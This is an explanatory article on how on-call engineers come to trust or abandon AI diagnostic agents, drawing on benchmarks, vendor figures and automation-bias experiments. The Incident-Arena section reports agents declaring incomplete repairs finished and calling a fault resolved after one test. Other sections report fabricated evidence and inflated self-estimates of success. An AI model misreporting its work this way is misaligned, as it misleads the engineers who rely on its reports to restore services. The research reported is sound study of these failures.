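# Operator trust in AI agents: why a few confident wrong diagnoses can lead teams to switch off automated tools

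## On-call work, diagnostic agents and what trust means

Operator trust in AI agents is the degree to which the people who run a technical system expect an AI tool to help them when the outcome is uncertain. It matters to software companies because many now use diagnostic agents, which are AI systems that investigate a failure in a running service on their own and report its probable cause. The report goes to the on-call engineer, the person on duty, often at night, to respond when the service fails. An agent that confidently names the wrong cause wastes the engineer's time during an outage. After a few such errors, the team may ignore the agent or turn it off, even if most of its reports are right. The subject involves both software operations and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Human factors researchers were already writing in the 1990s about operators who neglect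 useful automation.

### From the alert to the fix

An incident is a failure or degradation of a running service that needs a response. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a review of automation in this field, describes a typical one. A company releases a new version of its payment service that stores objects in memory without any limit. Memory fills up. The program stalls repeatedly while it frees space, payment calls slow down, and the checkout service retries its requests. The retries add traffic, and response times climb past the company's own limit. Monitoring software then raises an alert.

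The slow responses are a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact, and the faulty release is the root cause. Zhao and colleagues define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. The distinction matters to the engineer because restarting the service may bring response times down for a while but leaves the fault in place, whereas going back to the previous version removes it.

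In SE Radio's podcast interview *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz describes how long on-call engineers take to respond to an alert and find its cause. He runs iLert, a German company that sells incident-response software. "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. Engineers at iLert's more mature customers acknowledge a page (an alert that rings their phone) within two minutes, and need perhaps two more to reach a laptop. They then open dashboards of metrics (measurements such as memory use), read logs (records of events that programs write) and look through recent changes to code and settings. Finding the root cause this way takes roughly 10 to 45 minutes, and up to an hour in complex incidents that tie up 10 to 30 people. The investigation figures come from Yildiz's conversations with customers, since iLert does not measure investigations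 outside its product.

Engineers often act before they know the cause. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes how this works at Google. The engineer typically has five minutes to acknowledge a page, then tries to stop the harm to users with one of a few standard measures: restart the program, roll back to an earlier version, move traffic elsewhere or add capacity. Only then does the engineer look for the root cause, and a written review, the postmortem, comes afterward. In the paper's simulated outage, an AI tool proposed a restart, the engineer approved it, and the restart failed. The tool then found that the failing program was the only unhealthy one in its cluster, which suggested that the infrastructure was not at fault. Once the engineer had directed it to the right source code, the tool traced the fault to a recent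 configuration change in under two minutes. Google is demonstrating its own product here, but the example shows why engineers sometimes still need a diagnosis after trying a quick fix.

### What the agent does

A diagnostic agent works between the alert and the engineer's first look at the screen. It runs a large language model in a loop, in which the model picks a tool, such as a log search, reads the result and picks the next step. Older automation followed runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems and help little in an incident that nobody foresaw.

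An alert usually starts the agent, but an engineer can start one by typing a description of the problem. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes a Google system that intercepts an alert before it reaches a human and has about two minutes to investigate. It queries monitoring data, logs, recent changes and a map of service dependencies in parallel, and looks up similar past incidents. It can read these sources but cannot change anything. iLert aims to finish a diagnosis in four minutes, so that it is ready when the engineer sits down, though some investigations take ten.

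*How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team of engineers*, by Shan and Ratchford, describes the reasoning loop of the agent sold by Datadog, a monitoring company. The agent forms a hypothesis about the cause, runs a query to test it, and keeps or rejects it based on the result. If the evidence supports a hypothesis, the agent splits it into narrower ones and tests those in turn. In the payment example, an agent might first suspect a slow database, find that the database responds at its normal speed, and reject that hypothesis. It might then check the latest release, find that memory use began to climb at the minute of the release, and examine the code changes to find out why.

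An agent may have little information to start from. Yildiz described an incident at iLert itself, in which a security fix blocked too many network connections and cut one service off from its database, so customers' public status pages stopped showing fresh metrics. In such a case, an engineer might tell the agent only that metrics were not working, at a company where many services involve metrics. Yildiz said the agent would list the running services, pick out likely candidates by name, search their logs for failures, and then check recently merged code changes for one that could explain the lost connection.

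The agent posts its result in the incident tool or channel where responders are already working. At Google, the post contains one probable cause, suggested steps for checking it, and links to the relevant dashboards or logs. A single lead is easier to use at 3 a.m. than a list of ten, but if it is wrong, the engineer has no second candidate to check.

People still mostly decide what to do after an agent posts a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems built on language models and found that 14 only gave advice, six could choose their own queries but not change anything, and two could alter the running service within tight limits. Advice alone can still help. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in an A/B test at Google, incidents with the posted hypothesis took 10% less time to mitigate on average. That average covers both good and bad diagnoses, so the post may still have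 slowed the engineer down in some incidents.

### False alarms, misses and wrong diagnoses

A false alarm is an alert with no incident behind it, and a miss is an incident that raises no alert. Both are detection errors, which engineers measure with figures such as recall, the share of real incidents that a detector catches. A wrong diagnosis happens later, when the alert is correct but the agent names the wrong cause. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat detection and diagnosis as separate stages with separate measures, and a system can do well at one and badly at the other.

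An early version of Datadog's agent made an error of this kind. A stream of messages had fallen behind because of a delay in one processing step. One of the agent's 12 queries pinpointed the delay, but others returned alarming, irrelevant signals, including critical errors in an upstream service, and the agent's summary gave the wrong root cause. In another incident, an early version reported that a program had crashed because it ran out of memory. That was true but closer to a symptom, since abnormally large messages had filled the memory. Half-right answers like this make an agent's accuracy hard to measure, because the result depends on how deep a diagnosis has to go to count as correct.

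The errors also affect the engineer differently. A false alarm interrupts the engineer's sleep, but a look at a healthy service may be enough to dismiss it. A miss takes none of the engineer's time until customers start to complain. A wrong diagnosis takes up time while the outage continues, and to find out that it is wrong, the engineer has to do part of the investigation that the agent was supposed to save. Findings about false alarms therefore do not necessarily apply to diagnostic agents, whose errors may take much longer to expose.

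### Confidence and calibration

A confident wrong diagnosis is a false root cause that the agent states without doubt or with a high confidence score. An example from the payment incident would be a post that read "Root cause: database overload". If the post instead listed database overload as one possibility and added that the agent had no data on memory use, it would still point toward the wrong cause, but the engineer would have a reason to keep looking. An agent can also abstain by reporting that it has too little evidence to name a cause. Google's AI Operator, an agent that may also carry out fixes for minor incidents, hands the case to a human when it cannot identify the root cause, and posts the history of its investigation so that the human does not have to start over.

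Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If an agent attaches 90% confidence to 100 diagnoses and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Two invented agents, each with 20 diagnoses, show how calibration differs from accuracy:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
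| B | 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Both agents are right 14 times out of 20, or 70% of the time. Agent A is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and all six of its errors are confident ones. Agent B is calibrated. Five of its six errors carry a warning, and the engineer knows which ten diagnoses to check first. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that put 70% on all 20 diagnoses would also be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the engineer tell right diagnoses from wrong ones.

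Even a well-calibrated agent makes confident errors. Agent B is perfectly calibrated, so one in ten of the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence is wrong. A team that receives 50 of these in a year should expect about five to be wrong.

Measuring calibration requires a record of which diagnoses were right. Yildiz said that iLert can time its agent's investigations precisely but cannot measure their accuracy as well, because engineers do not press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button even when prompted. Google collects its records at a more convenient moment, when an engineer declares an incident mitigated. The system then suggests a description of the fix, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects it. This yields reliable data on what ended the incident, which may differ from what caused it.

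### Trust, dependence and disuse

Trust is an operator's expectation of a tool, and dependence is what the operator does with its output, so one can be high while the other is low. An engineer who doubts the agent may still follow its advice at 3 a.m. because the service is unfamiliar and no colleague is awake. Another may think highly of the agent but hardly use it, because they know the service well enough to fix it before the agent posts its report. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named trust as one influence on whether people use automation, alongside mental workload and risk. They added that these influences interact and that people differ so much that use is hard to predict. How often engineers open an agent's reports is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

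Parasuraman and Riley also supplied the standard vocabulary for how people use automation and what can go wrong. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. It includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output in place of one's own checking. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and the two researchers name false alarms as a common reason for it. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so operators get many alarms for each real event. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers and managers without regard for the effect on the people who remain responsible for it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

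For an on-call team, misuse would be rolling back a healthy release because the agent blamed it. Disuse would be muting the agent's posts and then spending 40 minutes on a fault that it had correctly identified in four minutes. Disuse implies a loss, so the term doesn't fit a team that sensibly mutes an agent whose posts take more time to check than they save. Someone who sees only the muted channel cannot tell the two cases apart.

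### How common the agents are and how far engineers trust them

The most direct figures come from Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software and scheduled its own diagnostic agent for general release in June 2026. Cisco's *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), the press release for Splunk's latest survey, reports that Oxford Economics questioned 2,050 IT operations and engineering professionals, from practitioners to executives, in ten countries in February and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* reports that 62% of respondents frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. According to Cisco, 20% of respondents use agents for this all the time.

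Help Net Security also reports that more than half have no way to measure whether the agents get it right. The closest figure in Cisco's release is that 56% cannot measure "AI workload metrics like LLM response quality", which could apply to any AI system. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about diagnosis than Help Net Security's wording suggests, though it fits what Yildiz said about the unused buttons.

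In Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026), 86% of respondents say that agents have helped them detect problems faster. Another 14% reported the opposite, but accounts of their answer differ. Help Net Security says that recovery became slower after agents arrived, while Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) says that problems became harder to detect and resolve. Infosecurity Magazine lists the extra time spent double-checking the agent among the main complaints, and Help Net Security reports that this is now called the "verification tax". All of these results are respondents' impressions, not timed recoveries.

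Programmers in general use AI less for running services. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Much of the difference from Splunk's 62% is probably due to who answered. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reaches many people who are never on call, whereas Splunk surveyed people in operations and engineering and asked specifically about agents.

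Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) is more detailed on trust, although its question covers AI tools and agents of every kind. Of the 14,304 people who answered, 48.0% trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions, 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 12.3% do not trust it for most work. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Stack Overflow combines the favourable answers to report that more than 87% have some level of trust, compared with 31% a year earlier, but that total includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. Easy verification, the condition set by nearly half of respondents, is hard to achieve during an outage, when checking a diagnosis can take as long as making one.

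## How a diagnostic agent reaches a wrong conclusion and states it firmly

Most errors behind a wrong diagnosis happen during the investigation, before the agent writes anything for the engineer. The engineer sees the conclusion and some supporting evidence, but not which queries the agent didn't run.

### One wrong diagnosis, step by step

In a hypothetical incident, an online shop's checkout service starts to time out at 2:10 p.m. because a reporting job has used up all the shop's database connections. An unrelated release of a new checkout version began at 2:05 and has reached half the servers. The agent looks up recent changes, finds the release and adopts it as its main hypothesis. It then finds hundreds of timeout errors in the checkout logs and counts them as support, although a database with no free connections would cause the same errors.

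The agent skips two queries that would have exposed its mistake. A count of open database connections would have led it to the reporting job, and a comparison of the servers would have shown that those on the old version were failing too. The agent posts that the 2:05 release broke checkout, cites the timeouts and recommends a rollback. The timeouts and the release are both real, so the engineer finds nothing false in the evidence and may not notice that the agent never looked at the database.

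*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong diagnosis. On 18 July 2022, Google's business customers could not attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. Engineers traced the fault to a configuration change in a load balancer, the system that spreads incoming requests across servers. A language model that read a summary of the incident blamed the file upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This diagnosis repeated the symptom and listed parts that almost any web service has.

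This answer is vaguer than the invented one, and the model had no tools to look up the configuration change. It still reads like an explanation, and it scored well on automatic measures that compare its wording with the engineers' account. Tran and colleagues found a pattern behind such scores. Engineers often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is what users noticed. Models tend to reproduce A, which is already in the summary, and miss B.

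### Sixteen kinds of reasoning failure

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists ways this reasoning goes wrong. The researchers gave six open-weight language models the alerts from 300 fault cases in two test systems, and a map of how each system's parts depend on one another. The models answered in a single pass in some runs, worked query by query in others, and planned the whole investigation first in the rest. In every run, the model had to produce three ranked hypotheses. The researchers read samples of the models' reasoning, drew up a list of 16 failures, and had GPT-5 label 3,073 runs with it. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled runs, with close agreement.

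They then compared how often a diagnosis was right with and without each failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Link with a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring bias | Settles on one hypothesis early and neglects others | At least 15 points lower |
| Failure to update belief | Keeps a claim that later results contradict | At least 15 points lower |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Picks evidence without a systematic order of priority | At least 15 points lower |
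| Repetition or failure to resume | Repeats plans or reasoning without progress | At least 15 points lower |
| Simulation or role confusion | Treats imagined query results as real | Higher in the loop, much lower with planning first |
| Excessive speculation | Guesses at length or in circles | Higher in the loop, much lower with planning first |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that shows the symptom | Higher, because of how the study counted |
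| Evidential insufficiency | Relies on evidence too weak for the claim | Higher, because of how the study counted |
| Fabricated evidence | Cites alerts or logs that do not exist | Less clear |
| Metric interpretation error | Misreads what a measurement means | Less clear |
| Temporal misordering | Puts an effect before its cause | Less clear |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a causal link that nothing supports | Less clear |
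| Unjustified instance specificity | Blames one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out | Less clear |
| Invalid inference pattern | Commits a logical fallacy | Less clear |
| Internal contradiction | Makes statements that conflict | Less clear |
| Arithmetic or aggregation error | Miscalculates | Less clear, and rare |

Runs with any of the first four failures were also at least 45% less likely, in relative terms, to be right. For example, a model that was right in 40% of its runs without anchoring would be right in at most 22% of its runs with it. These are associations, and a difficult incident could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer, so preventing the anchoring might not eliminate the whole difference.

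The two odd results for weak evidence and confused provenance come from the three-hypothesis rule. The researchers counted a run as correct if any of its hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any of them had the flaw, so a run with a good first guess and a far-fetched third one counted as both. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often gave a strained second or third hypothesis because the task required one.

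In the hypothetical incident, the agent settled early on the release as the cause and relied on evidence that fitted two explanations equally well. It fabricated nothing, so a check for made-up logs would not have caught the error.

More data did not always help the models. When the researchers withheld traces, which record a request's path from service to service, accuracy often rose, by as much as 6 or 7 percentage points. With traces, the models had tended to concentrate on which service called which and ignore other links, such as two services sharing a machine. But withholding metrics typically cut the models' accuracy at locating the fault by 7 to 15 points.

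The study tested Llama 3.2 and 3.3, two sizes of Qwen 3, Command R+ and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind current models. At best, a model's three guesses included the correct component and fault type in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. The list is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of failure occur than how often they occur.

Newer models fail in similar ways. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, read failed investigations by a range of models and found agents that took the noisiest component for the cause, or stopped after finding one abnormal component. Others treated a crashed program's missing logs as a lack of evidence, when their absence was a clue. Some agents created misleading evidence, for example by testing a connection on the wrong port and treating the resulting refusal as a symptom of the incident. The researchers chose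 these runs for variety, so they cannot say how common each error is.

### How often agents find the cause

Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy by injecting faults into two demonstration applications, a shop with 11 services and a train-ticket system with 41. Both ran on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines. For each of 754 cases, the researchers confirmed that the fault had taken effect and recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. Every agent then worked from these same recordings but chose its own queries. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

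The eleven models averaged 59% correct on the shop and 49% on the ticket system. GLM-5.1 did best on the shop, with 78%, and GPT-5 did best on the ticket system, with 68%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of fault. On the ticket system, GPT-5 got 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones right, but none of the hard ones. The hard cases were performance faults, such as slow networks, in which the services could look healthy. No model got more than 29% of them right.

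The software around the model also affected the scores. In a separate test that allowed more queries, GLM-5.1 scored 81% on the shop and 55% on the ticket system when run in a simple loop. The same model scored 86% and 67% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Tran and colleagues tested diagnosis from text alone. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed the sentences that gave away the cause, and asked eight models to name it. Because shared wording raises the automatic scores, the team's own reading of 375 answers from GPT-4.1 and two smaller open-weight models is more informative. The team judged 99 of these answers (26.4%) correct, and only seven of those precise.

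The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 276 answers marked wrong. The summaries often contained too little information to identify one, so a careful engineer would probably have declined much more often.

Some agents also diagnose incidents that do not exist. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, tested four agents on a demonstration application, once with a fault and once without. The agents correctly identified the root cause 75% of the time when there was a fault, but some also reported incidents on the healthy system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent an average of 348 seconds per question on the healthy system and 92 on the faulty one. The researchers work for Causely, which sells a product meant to prevent such errors, and they tested only one fault.

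### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having confirmed it. For each case, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigation has to establish and allowed for different ways to reach them. On the shop, GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases, which is nearly half of its correct answers. On the ticket system, it did so in 29.4% of all cases, or more than 40% of its correct answers.

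In one case the researchers describe, involving an unnamed model, the response time for a product catalogue's slower requests rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent checked alerts, logs and settings, and reported an artificial delay in the program's code. The diagnosis was correct, as the code contained an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent had never opened the code.

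To check whether their own lists were at fault, the researchers audited 100 such investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a telling log message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that still fitted several causes. Only five had established the cause by a valid route missing from the lists. GPT-5 averaged fewer than six of the 20 steps allowed on the shop, so it could have checked much further.

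The habit of stopping at a familiar log message is hard to notice because it often works. If a message accompanies a particular fault nine times out of ten, an agent that looks no further will be right nine times out of ten. Its one wrong report will probably look much like the nine correct ones. An evaluation that marks only final answers gives full credit to the correct diagnoses reached this way.

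Collecting all the evidence does not guarantee a right answer either. Qwen3-14B had all the evidence it needed and still named the wrong cause in 21.7% of cases on the shop, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5, a much larger model.

### Agents that repair the system themselves

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to repair live systems. Its 20 tasks use two real open-source business applications and a workplace chat system that the team built. An agent has an hour, and it passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and nothing outside the permitted scope has changed. No one grades the cause that the agent names, so the results measure diagnosis only indirectly.

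Across 3,000 attempts, the best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Extra reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per attempt more than doubled.

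The agents were poor judges of when they had finished. In tasks with more than one fault, they made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts, of which 15 passed. They declared the job complete in 549 of the 595.

A side experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how a false report of this kind can arise. They altered one task so that a hidden process restored the database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had tested the database only once, and the test had succeeded because it ran in the brief interval before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 runs ended in a real repair and a correct report. The agent's evidence in the altered task was real, but one successful test was too little to support its claim. The experiment covered one configuration on one artificial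 task, so it doesn't show how often such reports occur in practice.

### A vendor's figures and the age of the models

ResolveAI, which sells diagnostic agents, published its own results on 19 November 2026 when it launched a model called SRE-1. On 49 difficult production cases, each run five times, training raised the share of single investigations that passed from 6.9% to 38.8%. Five investigations combined matched the strongest general model the company had tested, which it did not name. On a separate set of 178 alerts, its complete product solved about twice as many incidents as general-purpose coding agents.

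According to the same announcement, customers report "up to 95%" accuracy in finding root causes. This figure, like the others here, comes from the seller. The 95% and the 38.8% can both be true, because the first is the best reported result on everyday alerts and the second is from a single run on cases chosen for difficulty. A buyer who expected 95% on a hard outage would probably be disappointed.

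The independent studies tested models of different ages. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with somewhat newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Tran and colleagues included GPT-5.2 in their automatic scoring but not in the hand check. Fu and colleagues used the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but not GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026.

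Their results suggest that the older scores now understate what agents can do. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of its attempts, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. But even the best configuration failed more than a third of its attempts.

### Why the models sound sure

Training explains part of the firm tone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods to two stages of it. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The researchers compare producing a true statement with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge if one counts the statements to which it gives a high probability as valid. They then prove a lower limit on the model's errors:

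err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is its error rate when classifying statements as valid or false, on an equal mix of the two. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. The last two terms are small in many cases, and the share of false output is then at least roughly twice the classification error rate.

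Misjudgments are unavoidable when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be worked out from a person's name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The inner workings of a private company's software are like birthdays in this respect. ResolveAI makes a similar point when promoting its own model, saying that no two companies run the same system and that incidents stay private. Unlike a model answering from memory, a diagnostic agent can look up the facts it needs. But when it hasn't looked something up, it may still assume that the system works the way others usually do.

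The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce such errors, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it removes some, including common misconceptions. They argue that confident guessing survives because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can therefore expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would be better. The researchers want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, since a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

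Tests of diagnosis have the same flaw. Wang and colleagues mark a missing answer as incorrect, Tran and colleagues count a refusal to name a cause as wrong, and Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses no matter how few the evidence supported. A developer who tuned an agent to do well on any of these tests would have no reason to teach it to abstain.

Human preferences add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to answer that way even when it is unsure.

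The quality of the resulting prose is a poor guide to whether it is right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Anyone who saw all three would know that the model was guessing, but each date looks like a fact on its own, and an on-call engineer normally sees only one diagnosis.

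It is less clear how far better training could solve this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews competing explanations of hallucination and cites a proof that no language model can avoid it on every input. It also cites evidence that larger models can assess fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. Both can be true because a model that is bound to make errors may still produce some signal of which answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. It is harder to get a useful model to give that answer at the right times.

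### Measurements of overconfidence

Recent studies have measured the gap between how often agents expect to succeed and how often they do. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 difficult programming tasks that require changes to several files. Agents estimated the chance of success after each attempt:

| Model family | Average estimate | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
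| GPT | 73% | 35% | 38 points |
| Gemini | 77% | 22% | 55 points |
| Claude | 61% | 27% | 34 points |

The agents' errors were mostly overestimates. They put the chance of success at 70% or more in 62% of failed attempts, but below 30% in only 11% of successful ones. A high estimate was therefore weak evidence that the work was sound.

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) covers tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, which are closer to on-call work. The models estimated their chances of success before starting, and all of them were overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate the least, by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated the most, by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its estimate on the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. If the same holds for outages, agents will be most overconfident in the hardest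 incidents.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks, though newer Claude models appeared to do so less than older ones. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. None of these three studies measured confidence in a diagnosis. Overconfidence probably carries over, since it appeared in every model and kind of task tested, but it could be much larger or smaller.

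### What a benchmark leaves open for a particular company

A benchmark score is only a rough guide to how an agent will perform on a company's own systems. GLM-5.1 had the highest score on Wang and colleagues' shop application, 78%, but scored 53% on the ticket system with the same tools and instructions. A company's own software would be a third system, probably with less documentation than either.

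The ranking of models changes from task to task. On one task from Fu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed 93% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27%. On another, GPT-6 Astra never passed and Opus 5.5 passed 87%. The best model on average may be a poor choice for the incidents a particular team has most often.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of incidents. Just under a quarter of Wang and colleagues' 754 cases are in the hard categories, performance faults and code defects. A company that already catches simple configuration mistakes before release would have a larger share of hard incidents and should expect lower accuracy than the overall score. The benchmark also gave agents a list of possible components and fault types to choose from, and each case had exactly one fault. In a real outage, nobody can supply a complete list, and several things may be wrong at once.

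Public incident reports avoid some of this artificiality, but Tran and colleagues could not rule out that some models had been trained on the same reports. The low scores make it unlikely that memorization helped much.

Another gap is that Wang and colleagues restored their test system to a clean state before injecting each fault, so an agent was unlikely to encounter an unrelated release that coincided with the failure, like the 2:05 release in the invented incident. A company that releases software dozens of times a day will have a recent release close to almost every incident, and most of those releases will not have caused the incident.

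## Why operators accept wrong diagnoses in the first place

A wrong diagnosis does less damage if the engineer spots the mistake before acting. Automation bias is one reason engineers may not spot it, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as by doing a needless rollback. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not report it. For example, if an agent's post discusses the latest release but not the database, an engineer may not check the database and so miss a problem there.

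A vendor of incident-response software has published a hypothetical example of a commission error, which it admits is slightly exaggerated. A page wakes an engineer at 3 a.m. The AI suggests that a recent software change is causing instability and asks the engineer to confirm a reboot of every server in Amsterdam, because rebooting solved similar problems the last few times. The engineer confirms. In fact, someone had changed a feature setting, which set off a harmless flood of log messages. The needless reboot interrupts customer traffic and triggers alerts in several regions. The example combines several conditions that researchers have linked to automation bias.

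### An experiment with a flight simulation

In the best-known experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions (*Does automation bias decision-making?*). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design of what appears to be the same experiment. Both that report and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describe 80 students in two groups.

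Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

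The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six others, and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

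Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six wrong instructions and only one followed none.

Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, the students with the aid did better than those without it. The abstract states that people without the aid did better, which is true of the unannounced events. A tool can therefore improve the average result and still cause errors that people would not have made without it.

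The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. They answered that question after the task, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

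In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, just as a second engineer on an incident call may be busy writing customer updates. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction from the aid made no difference either. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

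### What happens to the operator's attention

In this research, complacency means insufficient monitoring of automation that usually works. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and most automation bias arise when attention shifts away from what the tool is handling. How far it shifts depends on the person, the situation and the tool. On this account, operators who accept a wrong diagnosis mainly fail to take in the contrary evidence, rather than taking it in and misjudging it.

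Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether people accept an automated aid's wrong diagnosis, using a task close to on-call work. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a space capsule's simulated life-support system, then gave 42 of them an aid that named the cause of each fault. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

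Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to expose the mistake. The students who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, but those who missed it did not.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one of the eleven knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

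An engineer who opens the dashboard linked in an agent's post may therefore not have checked the diagnosis. On-call engineers also have a harder task than these students, because the readings in the simulation always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. In a real incident, the evidence may be as ambiguous as the timeouts in the checkout example.

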